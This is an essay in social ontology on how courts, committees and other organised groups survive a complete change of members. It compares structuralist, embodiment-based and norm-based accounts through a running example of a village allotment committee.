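Gabriel Uzquiano gave the best-known argument that a court is something more than its judges in *The Supreme Court and the Supreme Court Justices* (2004). The argument begins with the familiar point that a court's membership changes. The Supreme Court ruled on *Roe v. Wade* twenty-one years before Stephen Breyer joined it in 1994. López de Sa quotes the argument at length in *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* (2007) to argue against it.

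One response to the puzzle is that "the Supreme Court" refers at any given time to whoever is on it then. Uzquiano argues against this using the ethics committee mentioned earlier, to which the Senate appoints all the justices and nobody else. His hardest version of the puzzle concerns the origins of the Court and the committee.

1. The ethics committee is one of the committees that the Senate assembled.
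2. The ethics committee is the Supreme Court.
3. So the Supreme Court is one of the committees that the Senate assembled.
4. No committee that the Senate assembled has the power to interpret the Constitution.
5. So the Supreme Court does not have that power.

The conclusion is plainly false, and Uzquiano thinks the mistake is in step 2. A body can't be one of the Senate's committees in one capacity but not in another, so it doesn't help to say that the justices do one thing *as* the Court and another *as* the committee.

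López de Sa answers with the example of the Chief Justice who also heads the ethics committee, a comparison that reappears in *Groups as Pluralities*. The same steps would show that the Chief Justice doesn't preside when the Senate tries a president, because nobody the committee's members elected presides at those trials. That premise is mistaken, because the members did elect someone who presides at them, though they didn't give him that job. Someone who thinks the Court is nine people can treat step 4 in the same way. The Senate did assemble nine people who can interpret the Constitution, though putting them on the ethics committee didn't give them that power.

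This reply seems good enough for groups that share members, but it fails for turnover, as the comparison with Boris Johnson did. The case for a further object therefore depends mainly on turnover, and the famous puzzle about the ethics committee adds less than one might expect.

Uzquiano proposed that a court is a group, meaning something composed of its members at a given time but able, unlike a set, to gain and lose them. Philosophers often call the relation between the members and the group constitution. Clay constitutes a statue without being the statue, since the clay would survive being squashed flat and the statue would not. Likewise, nine people constitute the Court now, and nine others constituted it in 1973.

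That describes the facts of turnover correctly, but it doesn't explain what has to be true of nine people for them to constitute a court. Uzquiano later proposed, in *Groups* (2018), that a group at a given time is nothing over and above some individuals as they exemplify a certain complex condition. In a queue, the condition is a spatial arrangement. A court needs a much more complicated one, since its judges remain a court when they go home.

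### Positions, relations and occupants

Katherine Ritchie has done the most to spell out such conditions. *Social Structures and the Ontology of Social Groups* (Ritchie 2020) defends a structuralist account of groups, including teams, committees, gender groups and racial groups. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) explains how the account works for organised groups. A social structure is a network of positions, which Ritchie calls nodes, connected by relations that define them. The members of a group are the things that occupy its positions. The group itself is a particular realisation of the network, rather than the network itself, which is abstract and could have other occupants.

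The allotment committee is easy to draw in this way. Suppose that each newcomer takes over the job of the person who left.

| Position | How it relates to the others | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | runs the meetings at which the treasurer and secretary vote | Ann | Dee | Dee | Dee |
| Treasurer | pays the bills that the chair and secretary approve | Bo | Bo | Eli | Eli |
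| Secretary | keeps a record of what the chair and treasurer decide | Cy | Cy | Cy | Fay |

All three positions are also related in that the occupants of any two elect the occupant of the third. The first two columns give the structure, which stays the same all year, and each of the last four gives the members at one date.

Lasagni treats membership as a status that depends on function, which explains why Ann stopped being a member in March. She still knows everyone on the committee and may have opinions about the shed, but she no longer runs the meetings. Her elbow was never a member because it has no function in the committee.

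At any one moment, groups are identical only if they have the same structure and the same occupants. But Ritchie held in 2013 that a group can change occupants over time, because it begins when some things realise its structure and lasts as long as they, or their replacements, go on realising it. On this view, the committee still exists with three new members, because someone runs the meetings, pays the bills and writes the minutes throughout.

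Ritchie's 2013 version, though, requires an occupant for every position. If Ann steps down as chair on Monday and Bo and Cy elect Dee on Thursday, there is no chair for three days, so nothing realises the structure. Taken strictly, the account implies that the committee stopped existing until Thursday, which hardly anyone would say. It needs to allow empty positions, as Kit Fine's version does.

### Fine's two kinds of embodiment

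Fine first worked out his theory for material things such as cars and sandwiches. *The Identity of Social Groups* (Fine 2020) applies it to families, colleges and committees, which he takes to be of the same general nature. He uses two operations for making a whole out of parts.

Rigid embodiment combines some objects that stand in a certain relation. Strohmaier (2019), in *There Are no Empty Groups*, gives the notation from Fine's earlier work:

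⟨a, b, c/R⟩

Here a, b and c are the objects, R is the relation between them, and the stroke stands for the operation that makes them one thing. For example, a ham sandwich is two slices of bread and a piece of ham, and the relation is that the ham is between the slices. The sandwich exists while that relation holds. Its parts belong to it timelessly, so the same bread with a different piece of ham would be a different rigid embodiment.

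A committee involves many relations, but the notation allows only one. Fine therefore combines the simple relations into a single complex one. For a family of John, Mary and their daughter Sue, he uses a relation that holds between three individuals when one is male and the others female, the first two are married, and the last is the child of both. For the allotment committee, R can be the relation that holds between x, y and z when x runs the meetings, y pays the bills, z keeps the minutes, and any two may elect a successor to the third. In January the committee is written as ⟨Ann, Bo, Cy/R⟩.

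Variable embodiment allows for change. It takes a principle, F, which selects a thing at each time, and makes one object that appears as those different things at their different times. Strohmaier writes the object as f = /F/ and suggests thinking of F as a function. Fine calls the things it selects manifestations. For the committee's full turnover, F selects the following:

F(January) = ⟨Ann, Bo, Cy/R⟩
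F(April) = ⟨Dee, Bo, Cy/R⟩
F(July) = ⟨Dee, Eli, Cy/R⟩
F(October) = ⟨Dee, Eli, Fay/R⟩

These are four different rigid embodiments, and none of them lasts the year. The committee is /F/, which is distinct from all four and has each as its manifestation in turn. So the landlord who bills the committee in October is billing numerically the same object that signed in February, even though none of its February members is still part of it. Unlike the stages in Copp's theory, the parts here are whole people, so all of Dee is part of the committee in October.

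The persistence condition can be put like this:

A committee that exists at one time is the same as a committee that exists at another if and only if the same committee-principle F selects a manifestation at each time.

A group can continue to exist while one of its positions is vacant. Fine represents a single-parent family as having the same structure as a two-parent one, but with one parental position empty. He also lets several individuals share a position, as when a family has two fathers. Between Monday and Thursday, then, the committee's manifestation is Bo and Cy with the position of chair vacant. The theory requires the committee to have some manifestation whenever it exists, and Strohmaier accepts the consequence that no group exists without at least one member or other part.

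The difficulty is how to choose F, and the 160,000 lists raised the same difficulty for sets and stages. F could select whoever holds the three posts under the rules, but other principles select the next village's committee from April, or nothing at all, and the theory alone doesn't determine which is right. Fine's condition is therefore only as informative as one's account of F. He does say that the constraints on a group's manifestations are essential to it, so the choice of F depends on what a committee essentially is. That is the right question, but his claim doesn't answer it.

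*Towards a Neo‐Aristotelian Mereology (2007)* compares the theory with Aristotle's and raises several concerns about it, including its operations. Guarino and Guizzardi (2025), in *Processes as variable embodiments*, mention criticisms of its formal principles, but they find it very powerful and use it to explain how the same process, such as the erosion of a cliff, can go on at different times. For groups, the theory's great merit is to show that it is coherent for strictly the same group to survive the replacement of all its members. We therefore don't have to hold either that a group ceases to exist when its first member leaves or that it is made of time slices.

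### What the parts contribute to the whole

A structured whole can take its features from its parts selectively, and Fine uses this to deal with some old puzzles. If all the fellows of All Souls College go on holiday to Corsica, the college stays in Oxford. Hawley holds that a group is where its people are, and Fine thinks this view gives up something obviously true. On Fine's account, the college consists of its fellows and its building, but only the building counts towards its location. A team is different because it is where its players are, so it would go to Corsica if they did.

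Positions also help explain what a group does. Fine suggests that for a country to declare war is for its leader to declare war, and that for a company to declare bankruptcy is for its chief financial officer to declare it. A leader can commit the rest of the country because of the position they occupy in its structure. This would be hard to explain if the country were merely the sum of its parts.

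This helps with the lease. Suppose Ann signed it as chair. Her signature bound the committee because she held that position, and it wouldn't have if she had signed as captain of the quiz team. Dee is now chair. The committee owed the rent in February and still does, and Dee is part of the committee. She didn't inherit the debt from Ann personally, and she needn't have promised Ann anything.

Fine also finds a circularity in the existence of some committees. A university department might have bylaws that say no committee may last more than a year unless the department consents. After a year, its grievance committee survives only if most members of the department agree that this very committee should continue. So one can't state the conditions for the committee's survival without mentioning the committee. Fine compares this to a mathematical definition that refers to the object it is meant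 to define. He suspects the social case is less troubling, because the conditions mention the committee only as something people have in mind.

He may be right that the circle does no harm to the committee, but it limits what the members' consent can settle. If someone doubts whether the October committee is the January one, the members' agreement that the January committee should continue doesn't resolve the doubt, because they may have been mistaken about which committee they were sitting on.

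### When the structure itself changes

Congress gave the Supreme Court six seats in 1789, ten in 1863 and nine in 1869. If a court lasts only as long as its structure, the Court of 1790 seems to have ended long ago, and justices who cite its rulings today seem to be citing a different court.

A change in the number of seats on the court is easy to accommodate, because several people can share a position. The structure can have one position for the Chief Justice and one for the associate justices, however many there are. Appointing another associate then changes who occupies the structure but not the structure itself. Other changes do alter the structure itself. Fine mentions companies that absorb other companies or shed whole departments, and countries that acquire a new system of government after a revolution. He also imagines a society called The Inconstants, whose policy is to reorganise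 themselves radically every year, and who would be threatened by a year without a change of structure.

Fine uses these examples against Ritchie's 2013 view, and they also count against Aristotle, who thought that a new constitution makes a new state. In Fine's notation, R can change over time. F can select ⟨Dee, Eli, Fay/R⟩ in October and ⟨Dee, Eli, Fay/R′⟩ in November, when they have agreed to take turns in the chair. Ritchie has since allowed that groups can persist through changes of structure, and suggests that a group's persistence may depend partly on its causal origin and the intentions of its members or of outsiders with authority over it. These are suggestions more than a theory, and unless the account limits which changes a group can survive, it may allow a committee to survive any change.

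Lasagni looks for the limit in whatever the structure depends on. According to Ritchie, a structure is social if it depends constitutively on social factors, such as agreements, laws, habits and beliefs. Lasagni quotes the definition, which is met if any one of these holds:

- defining the structure requires some mention of social factors;
- the structure could not exist without them;
- they ground it, meaning that it exists in virtue of them.

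Lasagni proposes that a group survives a change of structure if and only if the change is consistent with the grounds of that structure.

She illustrates it with a prize committee that switches from majority voting to unanimity. If its charter permits either method, or lets the members choose, the committee survives the switch. If the charter forbids unanimous voting and gives the members no power to change the rule, the group that votes unanimously is a numerically different group. She also considers an unforeseen change, in which the members appoint a spokesperson and the charter doesn't address this. The committee survives this too, unless something else that grounds its structure rules it out, such as an outside authority with sole control of appointments. Her real example is the Italian Parliament, which went from 945 members to 600 after a referendum in September 2020. It is still the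 same parliament because the change was compatible with the constitution.

The verdict on Italy is surely right, but the one on the disobedient prize committee is much harder to accept. Lasagni says the change would probably bring sanctions, but it is not clear who would deserve them. If the group that voted unanimously is new, the committee that was bound by the charter no longer exists, and the new one is being punished under a charter that its structure isn't based on. One could punish the individuals, but people ordinarily say that *the committee* broke its rules, which makes sense only if it still existed when it broke them. A group's rules may well determine which changes it is entitled to make, but it doesn't follow that they determine which changes it can survive.

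A feature of a court can be essential to a country's constitution without being essential to the court itself, though the two are easy to confuse. In *The Supreme Court in Canada's Constitutional Order*, Glover (2019) recounts that the majority in the *Supreme Court Act Reference* concluded that the Court and some of its key features had become essential to Canada's constitution. Glover disputes the history behind this conclusion. Even if the majority was right, the Court may not need those features to remain the same court. If a government had unlawfully altered one of them, Canadians would have complained about what it had done to their Supreme Court, rather than thinking that a different court had replaced it.

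So Lasagni's rule works better as a sufficient condition than as a necessary one. If the grounds allow a change, that is a good reason to think the group survives it. If they forbid it, the group may still survive, probably depending on how much of the old arrangement is left. A village committee that breaks one of its voting rules is still the same committee, but it probably isn't if its members stop managing allotments, throw away the minutes and only hold quizzes.

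Lasagni herself also points out that grounds can be hard to identify, because some are written down but others are habits or beliefs that nobody has ever stated. She adds that grounds change. A company can amend its statute by a procedure that everyone accepts, but a family changes gradually, without a vote, as when a couple separate but remain legally married. When the change is gradual, there may be no fact about exactly when the old structure lost its basis.

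### Groups that share a structure

Unlike the simplest accounts of groups, this one has little difficulty distinguishing groups with the same members, because the relations between those members can differ. In January the committee is ⟨Ann, Bo, Cy/R⟩ and the quiz team is ⟨Ann, Bo, Cy/Q⟩, where Q is the relation of playing quizzes together under a captain.

Suppose a village has an allotment committee and an orchard committee with the same posts and rules. Ann chairs both, Bo is treasurer of both and Cy is secretary of both. The committees have the same members, related to each other in the same ways, yet they seem to be two groups. A structuralist can reply that a group's structure includes its relations to things outside it. Ritchie counts a team's place in a league as part of its structure, and the orchard committee has a relation to the orchard that the allotment committee lacks. Fine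 could count the land as a part of each group, since he allows groups to include buildings and places as well as people.

Even if two groups had the same outside relations, Fine could still distinguish them by their principles, which can select the same thing now but different things later. For example, two reading clubs with the same members, officers and books could be distinct if electing a new member to one wouldn't make her a member of the other. If the clubs could not differ in any such way, it would be doubtful whether there were two.

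The next village's allotment committee has the same posts and rules as the first, but its members are Gus, Hal and Ivy. At any one time the two committees are different groups, because a group is a realisation of a structure and these are different realisations. Turnover makes it harder to say which committee is which. Suppose that over several years each committee elects the other's members as its own retire, always by the rules, until Dee, Eli and Fay run the next village's allotments and Gus, Hal and Ivy run the first village's. Because the two structures have been exactly alike throughout, the arrangement of posts doesn't show whether the committees have exchanged members or two sets of people have stayed together and exchanged allotments.

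Most people would say that the members had moved and the committees had stayed where they were. They would point to the lease, the minute book, the land and the series of elections going back to the founding meeting. A structuralist can include these in the account, as Lasagni does when she says that each group has its own relations to its surroundings and needs examining separately. The structure is then the particular set of posts that *this* charter created, rather than any set of a chair, a treasurer and a secretary. No other group can share it, so the objection fails. The drawback is that the history of those posts and the rules for filling them now explain the committee's survival through complete turnover more than the arrangement of the posts does.

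### Whether a position can require a human being

All the members in these examples have been people, but the general idea of a structure doesn't require this. Lasagni cites Kathrin Koslicki's view that the positions in a structured object constrain both what type of thing can occupy them and how the occupants are arranged. A position could therefore be open only to human beings.

Ritchie allows that, as a limiting case, a position might require one particular person, so that the group could replace its other members but not that one. Lasagni's example is the band Florence and the Machine. When the drummer Christopher Hayden left in 2018, fans still regarded it as the same band, but they probably would not have done so if Florence Welch had left. Other possible examples are the Beatles and the Italian party Forza Italia under Silvio Berlusconi.

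Fine's theory doesn't fit groups like this perfectly. *De‐Fining Material Things (2019)* argues that it can't account for "nucleated wholes", which have some of their immediate parts timelessly and others only for a time. A rigid embodiment has all its parts timelessly, and a variable one has only temporary material parts. Perhaps the band doesn't need a timeless part, and it is enough that F never selects a line-up without Welch, so that she belongs to the band as long as it exists. Similarly, a principle could select only committees of human beings without requiring any particular one to be on them.

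On Lasagni's view, whether a group has such a principle depends on its grounds. The requirement that Welch be the singer may come from an agreement among the musicians, a record contract or the fans' beliefs. A requirement that members be human could have similar sources. The allotment rules might allow only village residents to serve, which would presumably exclude an AI system even though nobody had one in mind. A statute might set a minimum age for judges.

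Sometimes the relations within a group require its members to be human. In Fine's example of a family, Sue is the child of John and Mary. If that means they are her biological parents, software could not replace either of them. Running a meeting, paying bills and keeping minutes do not obviously require a human. Lasagni says that only individuals or groups occupy positions in organised groups, so an AI system would have to count as an individual to occupy one, but "individual" need not mean "human being".

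The case is harder if no one ever said whether members must be people. The committee's rule is that when a member leaves, the other two elect a replacement. If Dee and Eli elect an AI system to replace Fay, they do something the rule neither provides for nor forbids, much like the members who appointed a spokesperson. On Lasagni's test, the committee survives unless something else rules that out. Everyone in the village has always taken for granted that the committee consists of people, and this unwritten belief might rule it out. But it is hard to tell whether the belief is a condition of the committee's existence or an assumption that no one had any reason to question.

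There is some reason to think that a group can usually survive dropping a silent assumption about who its members will be. For centuries, many courts and clubs assumed that their members would be men, and some wrote this down. When they admitted women, hardly anyone concluded that the old court or club had ceased to exist, even among those most upset about it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an AI system differs from any human member far more than men and women differ from each other, and some posts may depend on what all humans have in common. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a group would end, and not merely change, when it elected its first non-human member.

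Where there is a rule that members must be human, ignoring it could have either of two results. Lasagni holds that if the new occupants fail to meet a structure's conditions, the resulting group is not the old one. One could also say that the AI system never became secretary, and that the post is vacant even though the system writes the minutes. The two results differ little if an AI system fills only one of the three posts, since Dee and Eli are still there, but if AI systems fill all three, the first result is a new committee and the second is no committee at all. Dee and Eli can avoid both results by removing the rule before the election, if their charter allows it. Such a rule keeps a group's membership human only as long as those who can amend it choose to keep it.

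## Groups held together by roles, norms and recognition

The allotment committee seemed to survive a complete change of members more because of its rules for filling posts than because of how the posts were arranged. Some philosophers treat such rules as central. They think a committee exists because some people have certain powers and duties, such as the power to let plots and the duty to pay for the shed, and that it lasts as long as those powers and duties stay in force, whoever has them. Norms here are standards for how people should act or how others should treat them. They include laws, written rules and unwritten customs.

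Peter French drew a contrast along these lines in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). An aggregate is a mere collection of people, such as those waiting at a bus stop, and if one of them leaves, what remains is a different collection. A conglomerate is an organisation, and its identity consists of more than the identities of its members, so it can survive changes in membership. French thought that conglomerates typically have decision procedures, enforced standards of conduct, and defined roles that give some members power over others. He was interested in how blame applies to each kind of group. Blaming an aggregate amounts to blaming the people in it, but one can blame a conglomerate without blaming every member.

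Conglomerates survive changes of membership more or less by definition, so calling a committee a conglomerate doesn't explain why it differs from a bus queue. To explain that, we need an account of what a role is and how people come to have one.

### Counting as a member

John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) contains the best-known answer, which is a formula:

X counts as Y in context C.

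X is a particular thing, or anything that meets certain conditions. Y is a status that brings a function with it, and Searle calls the two together a status function. A piece of paper from the right printing works, for example, counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States. As Passinsky (2021), in *Norm and Object*, explains, Searle thinks people create such facts by collectively accepting the rule, and that a status usually carries rights, duties or permissions. The committee's rule might be:

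A resident whom the other two members elect (X) counts as a member of the allotment committee (Y) in this village (C).

This rule does not name anyone, so it can still apply after Ann, Bo and Cy have left. When Bo and Cy voted for Dee in March, she met the condition, and the village did not have to accept anything new about her in particular. Only the founders need a separate rule, because there were no members to elect them.

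We can use the formula to work out who is on the committee, but not whether it is the same committee as before. Passinsky points out that Searle's theory mainly concerns facts, such as the fact that Dee is a member, and facts don't persist and change as committees do. Searle writes that a twenty-dollar bill is the same object as the piece of paper, with a new status. If the committee is likewise just some people with a new status, then different people would be a different committee. But Searle also describes governments, money and universities as placeholders for patterns of activities. On that view, perhaps there is strictly no committee, only villagers who meet, rent out plots and pay bills.

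*Do corporations have minds of their own?* develops an economical view of this kind, identifying institutions with systems of status roles. It argues that individual agents do everything an institution does, even over a period in which every role changes hands. Ann signed the lease, Bo paid the first bills and Eli paid the later ones, and no other agent had to act. This account seems right about paying bills. It shows that roles can outlast their occupants without any mind or will beyond the occupants' own, but it leaves open what makes Eli's role the same one Bo had.

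Searle's rules depend on people accepting them. Many philosophers look for this acceptance among the group's own members, who form an intention together, as two people do when they dance a tango. Hindriks argues instead, in *The Status Account of Corporate Agents*, that outsiders can bring a corporate agent into existence by granting some individuals a status. Early universities, for example, needed the pope's recognition to award degrees such as the doctorate in theology, though their scholars could lecture and examine without it.

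The Catholic Church still does this. Under an instruction from the Congregation for Catholic Education (2020), the Congregation incorporates an institute by decree. If the institute doesn't already have juridic personality, which is the standing to have rights and duties in church law, the decree must expressly grant it.

Hindriks also divides Searle's formula into two kinds of rule. Constitutive rules give the conditions for having a status, and status rules give what the status allows and requires. For the committee, they might be:

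- Constitutive rule: three residents who have come through the proper elections are the allotment committee.
- Status rule: the allotment committee may let the plots and must pay for the shed.

The division is useful because "the same rules" could mean either kind. If the village adds a fourth seat, it changes only the conditions for being the committee, whereas taking away the power to evict tenants changes only what the committee may do. *Can There Be Institutions Without Constitutive Rules?* emphasizes powers and argues that institutions differ from ordinary social practices because social norms govern them. On that view, three villagers who rented out the plots by long custom could be an institution even if nobody had a name for them.

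### Norms as part of the group

Passinsky goes further than Searle by holding that norms are literally parts of social objects. She imagines two people on a desert island who agree that a river will be the border between their territories. The border can't simply be the river, because the river existed before the agreement and would still exist if humankind perished, and neither is true of the border. She concludes that the border has a material component, the river, and a normative component, something like the obligation not to cross without the other person's consent.

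The material components of a committee are its members. Passinsky's example is a university's graduate admissions committee, whose normative component is the relation of together having the power to admit graduate students. The members are replaceable, unlike those of a married couple, which can't come to consist of two other people. In slightly simplified form, her condition for the existence of such an object is:

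x exists at time t if and only if (i) some suitable things m₁, …, mₖ are the material components of x at t, and (ii) m₁, …, mₖ stand in the normative relations R₁, …, Rₙ at t.

The kind of thing that x is determines both the relations R₁ to Rₙ and what is suitable to be a component. Passinsky contrasts this with Ritchie's view of groups as structures, on which the relation among the members might be *admitting* students together. If Dee, Eli and Fay let no plots between November and February, they aren't letting plots together during those months, but they still have the power to let them. Powers are therefore better than activities at explaining why an idle committee still exists.

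But clause (i) takes for granted which people are the components of x. Suppose the villagers dissolve the committee one evening and set up a new one the next morning, with the same powers and the same three members. Most people would say this is a second committee, and the landlord might want to know whether it has taken on the lease. Yet the condition doesn't show whether one committee has existed or two, because the people and their powers are the same as the day before.

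Thomasson's *The Ontology of Social Groups* starts from the words people use for groups. Each word has application conditions, the conditions under which it refers to something. If a department meeting nominates three people to a climate committee and they accept, there is a climate committee, and nothing more has to happen. Effingham had objected that only wizards can bring things into existence by uttering a few phrases. Thomasson replies with the example of a conjuror who drops a left glove and a right glove into a hat and pulls out a pair of gloves, which takes no magic.

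She thinks people need words for groups in order to organise their lives together. Without them, people wouldn't know whom to obey, whom to ask for help or what others expected of them. She distinguishes three kinds of norm: internal norms about how members should behave, structuring norms that give different members different duties, and external norms about how outsiders should treat members. People are a social group when at least one of these kinds of norm unites them. By this standard, left-handed people in the United States are not a social group today, but they would be in a society that took left-handedness as a sign of being in league with the devil.

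A group can therefore end while people who would have belonged to it live on. Slaveholding societies in the American South and European colonies classed some people as "quadroons" or "octoroons", according to how much African ancestry they had, and gave them different legal rights. Thomasson says those groups ceased to exist when the norms faded, although there are still people with the same ancestry. This is the reverse of a group surviving the replacement of its members. It is good evidence that norms matter to the existence of at least some groups, since nothing else about the people need have changed.

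Thomasson gives no explicit rule for when a group survives turnover, but her approach extends easily to that question. Anyone who has mastered the word "committee" knows when to call something the same committee again, and so knows that a committee doesn't end when its chair steps down. A critic will answer that this only shows how people talk, just as they say they catch the same bus every morning even when it is a different vehicle. Thomasson's reply about existence seems to apply here too. If a committee meets all the conditions for being the same one, denying that it is the same is false and doesn't make a theory simpler. That reply is convincing where usage is settled, but it helps less with cases that users of the word never had to consider, such as a committee whose members are software.

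### What puts the conditions in place

Dee is on the committee because Bo and Cy elected her. Their vote put her there because the founding meeting had adopted a rule giving such votes that effect. The election and the founding meeting both explain her membership, but in different ways, since the election made her a member and the meeting set the conditions for being one.

Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, calls the facts that set up such conditions anchors, and he distinguishes them from causes. If the founders chose elections because the next village had them, that village's example helped cause their decision, but the decision is the anchor. Customs and regular patterns of behaviour can also be anchors.

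His main example of an organised group is the elected standing committees of the faculty at Tufts University, for which he gives roughly these conditions:

- a committee begins when the faculty has gone through the required voting and setting up;
- it continues for as long as the college exists and the faculty has not disbanded it;
- some people make it up at a given time if they have come through the prescribed rotations, in an unbroken sequence of memberships going back to its beginning;
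- committees are identical if they originate in the same founding act.

The faculty established most of these conditions by enacting its handbook. Epstein thinks the last one rests instead on how people have distinguished formally established committees in the past. Under that condition, the dispute over the accounts has a clear answer, because the committees of the December evening and the following morning had different founding acts. None of the conditions requires any particular person to stay, so a Tufts committee can survive the replacement of all its members.

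Other groups have different persistence conditions. Epstein considers street musicians who play at 500 Boylston Street from ten until two on a Monday. Players can join and leave as they like, but the group ends once the music has stopped for more than a few minutes, and whoever plays there on Tuesday is a different group. He allows that some organised groups have their members essentially, so that no member can be replaced. He doubts that there is a single persistence condition for all social groups, or even for all organised ones. This makes the theory less neat but more believable, since a university committee and a pickup band probably don't end in the same way.

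Epstein also uses norms to separate groups that share everything else. He imagines two groups, each consisting of Alice, Bob and Carol, that must begin on 1 January 2017 and end on 31 January. One has the right to assign parking spaces and the other the right to assign mailboxes. They have the same members, dates and conditions of membership, but they are different groups because they have different powers.

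### Rules, handover and recognition

Three things in these accounts might make a later committee the same as an earlier one: the content of its norms, the transmission of norms and posts from earlier members to later ones, and continued recognition by members or outsiders. Dee, Eli and Fay have all three in October, so their case can't show which of them matters. It helps to remove one at a time.

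| What happens in November | Same rules | Handover | Recognition by the village | Same committee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Eli and Fay adopt a new rule book | no | yes | yes | very probably |
| Newcomers take the posts on their own initiative | yes | no | yes | doubtful |
| The village ignores Dee, Eli and Fay | yes | yes | no | in some respects |

In the first case, Dee, Eli and Fay change the rules using a power that the old rules gave them. The new rules provide for five members, drawn by lot from the tenants, and a chair who decides alone after hearing the others. Almost none of the old rules survive, but the villagers would still say that their committee had changed its rules. They would hesitate only if it had also changed its purpose and started to run a cinema. So rules about procedure seem to matter much less than rules about what the committee is for.

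In the next case, Dee, Eli and Fay leave the country without a word. Jo, Kit and Lou, who have never met them, find the rule book in the shed, take the three posts and follow the book exactly. The villagers are relieved and pay them the rents. It is equally natural to say that Jo, Kit and Lou have revived the committee or that they have started a new one on the old pattern. The first description is tempting partly because the villagers' memories supply some of the link between old and new members that the old members failed to provide.

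In the last case, Dee, Eli and Fay go on meeting and keeping minutes, but the gardeners pay their rent to the parish clerk, and nobody answers the committee's letters. Something has clearly survived, as a government in exile does. It is much less clear that it still has the power to rent out plots, which on Passinsky's view would make it an allotment committee. A court might still uphold that power if it comes from law, but the power is gone if it only ever came from custom.

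The cases suggest that handover does most to connect a committee with its past and that recognition does most to keep its powers in effect, though they don't show that either is strictly necessary. A handover can also be complete or partial, and psychologists can test in the laboratory how well newcomers learn a group's norms from the old members.

### When the rules change too

One objection is that norms change as well as members. Over thirty years the committee might amend its rule book until no original sentence remains. If the committee lasts only as long as its norms stay the same, it ended with the first amendment. If it can survive amendments, something must link the old norms to the new ones, and that link, more than the norms, explains why the committee still exists.

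Passinsky accepts the first half of this but denies that a social object can ever change its normative components, though the way they are realised can change. For example, the power to admit graduate students might at one time be realised as the power to admit master's students, and later as the power to admit both master's and PhD students. Similarly, the allotment committee could keep its general power to manage the allotments through thirty years of amendments to the details.

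This deals with most amendments, but it depends on describing the norm at the right level of generality. The power to let twelve plots at thirty pounds a year is too narrow, because the committee would end when the rent went up. If the norm is just the power to manage something in the village, it is too broad, and the committee could become the fire brigade. Passinsky can answer that the committee's kind fixes the level, because an allotment committee must have power over allotments. But then no group can change its kind. A charity that helps to wipe out the disease it was founded to fight, and then turns to another disease, may have to count as a new charity, even though its donors and creditors would consider it the same one.

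Another reply is that the rules for amendment link the old norms to the new ones. New norms belong to the old committee if the old norms allowed the change, and any number of such changes can follow one another. But like Lasagni's test for changes of structure, this seems to give the wrong result for committees that change their rules unlawfully.

Lawful descent from a group's norms is also not enough to make later norms belong to the same group. Epstein notes that Tufts committees have the power to create subcommittees. Suppose the allotment committee uses such a power to set up a compost subcommittee. The subcommittee's norms come from the committee's norms by a proper procedure, but the subcommittee isn't the committee. An amendment gives new rules to the same body, while creating a subcommittee gives rules to a new one. But this distinction relies on the idea of the same body, which the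 chain of rules was supposed to explain.

Epstein's account offers a better solution, because his conditions lie partly outside the committee. The faculty votes on changes to a committee's structure and functions, and the committee lasts until the faculty disbands it. None of the committee's own rules has to stay constant, and the faculty can keep the committee and its subcommittee separate. The problem is that the condition mentions the faculty and the college, which are also groups with changing members and rules. One can appeal again to a larger body, such as the state that chartered the college, but a sovereign state has no larger body to decide whether it is still the same state.

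At that point the norm theorist may have only practice to rely on. People go on paying the same taxes, citing the same judgments and correcting each other's mistakes, and these habits determine what counts as the same state. This is less satisfying than a written rule, and after some revolutions there is probably no definite answer to whether the state is still the same one. But written rules also depend on such habits for their force, so the norm theorist hasn't lost much by admitting that practice settles the matter.

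### Strangers with the rule book

Another objection is that the view lets groups survive too easily. Suppose everyone leaves the village and it is empty for sixty years. Settlers then arrive from another country, find the rule book under the shed floor, think it sensible, and choose a chair, a treasurer and a secretary by its rules. If a committee is just certain norms in force, the old committee seems to be back. But the settlers have never heard of Ann, and they would reasonably be baffled if the landlord's granddaughter billed them for the last of the rent.

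The example becomes harder to accept if somebody photocopies the book and two parties of settlers, in different valleys, each follow a copy. As with the two ships of Theseus, at most one of their committees could be the original, so following the original's rules can't be enough to make a committee the original. Passinsky makes a related point against philosophers who compare states to novels. There can't be a second copy of the United States in the way there can be many copies of *Anna Karenina* at the same time.

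The norm theorist can reply that the settlers' rules are new norms with the same wording as the old ones. The old rules were in force because a founding meeting had adopted them and the villagers then lived by them, whereas the new ones are in force because the settlers chose to adopt them. Epstein's conditions for faculty committees would give the same result, since the settlers don't belong to an unbroken sequence of memberships and their committee has its own founding act.

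It is harder to say how much connection is needed, but the Catholic Church requires surprisingly little. Canon 120, as reproduced by IntraText, makes a juridic person perpetual by nature, though it ends if the competent authority suppresses it or if it has not acted for a hundred years. If a group of this sort has only one member left, that member can exercise all its rights. A religious body that had done nothing for sixty years would therefore still exist in church law, and people who had never met its last active members might presumably take up its work. But the Church has been there the whole time, with records and officials, and could have suppressed the body, whereas the settlers have only a book.

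A group can therefore survive the replacement of all its members fairly easily, but something must still connect the old members to the new ones. The members themselves need not provide that connection, as long as somebody has preserved the group's position for new members to fill.

### Whose recognition counts

In canon law an authority recognizes the group, but not every group needs such an authority. Thomasson points out that a secret society can have strict rules for its members and no norms for outsiders, who don't know who belongs to it. Its members' recognition must then be enough. For racial groups and social classes, outsiders' norms about how to treat certain people can be enough to make them a group, even if those people share no norms of their own and object to the treatment.

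Recognition also need not be conscious. According to Thomasson, what surprises, offends or embarrasses people often reveals their norms, and someone may follow a norm while sincerely denying that it exists. The villagers may never have thought about whether the committee exists, but they recognise it in practice when they pay it rent and complain that it let a good plot to someone's cousin.

One plausible answer is that the people whose recognition counts are those who must cooperate for a particular power to work. The chair's power to call a meeting needs only Eli and Fay to turn up. The power to let plots needs gardeners who respect the boundaries. The power to take on a lease needs a landlord and, in the end, a court. This explains why the committee the village ignored in November seemed to survive in some respects and not in others. It also explains why members can't settle everything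 among themselves. If they could, any three people would become the allotment committee just by agreeing that they were.

Within a century the gardeners, the landlord and the judges who recognise the committee will all have died too. Normally this does no harm, because newcomers to the village learn from their neighbours whom to pay, and so recognition is handed over in much the same way as the posts. But suppose it isn't handed over, and a mistake in a guidebook leads the settlers' children to believe that their committee is the one Ann chaired. Their belief may give the committee prestige and even some new powers, and recognition can make Jo the chair today, because statuses depend on what people accept. But recognition can't change what happened sixty years earlier, so it can't make it true that today's committee signed Ann's lease, unless "the same committee" just means "the one that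 people treat as the same".

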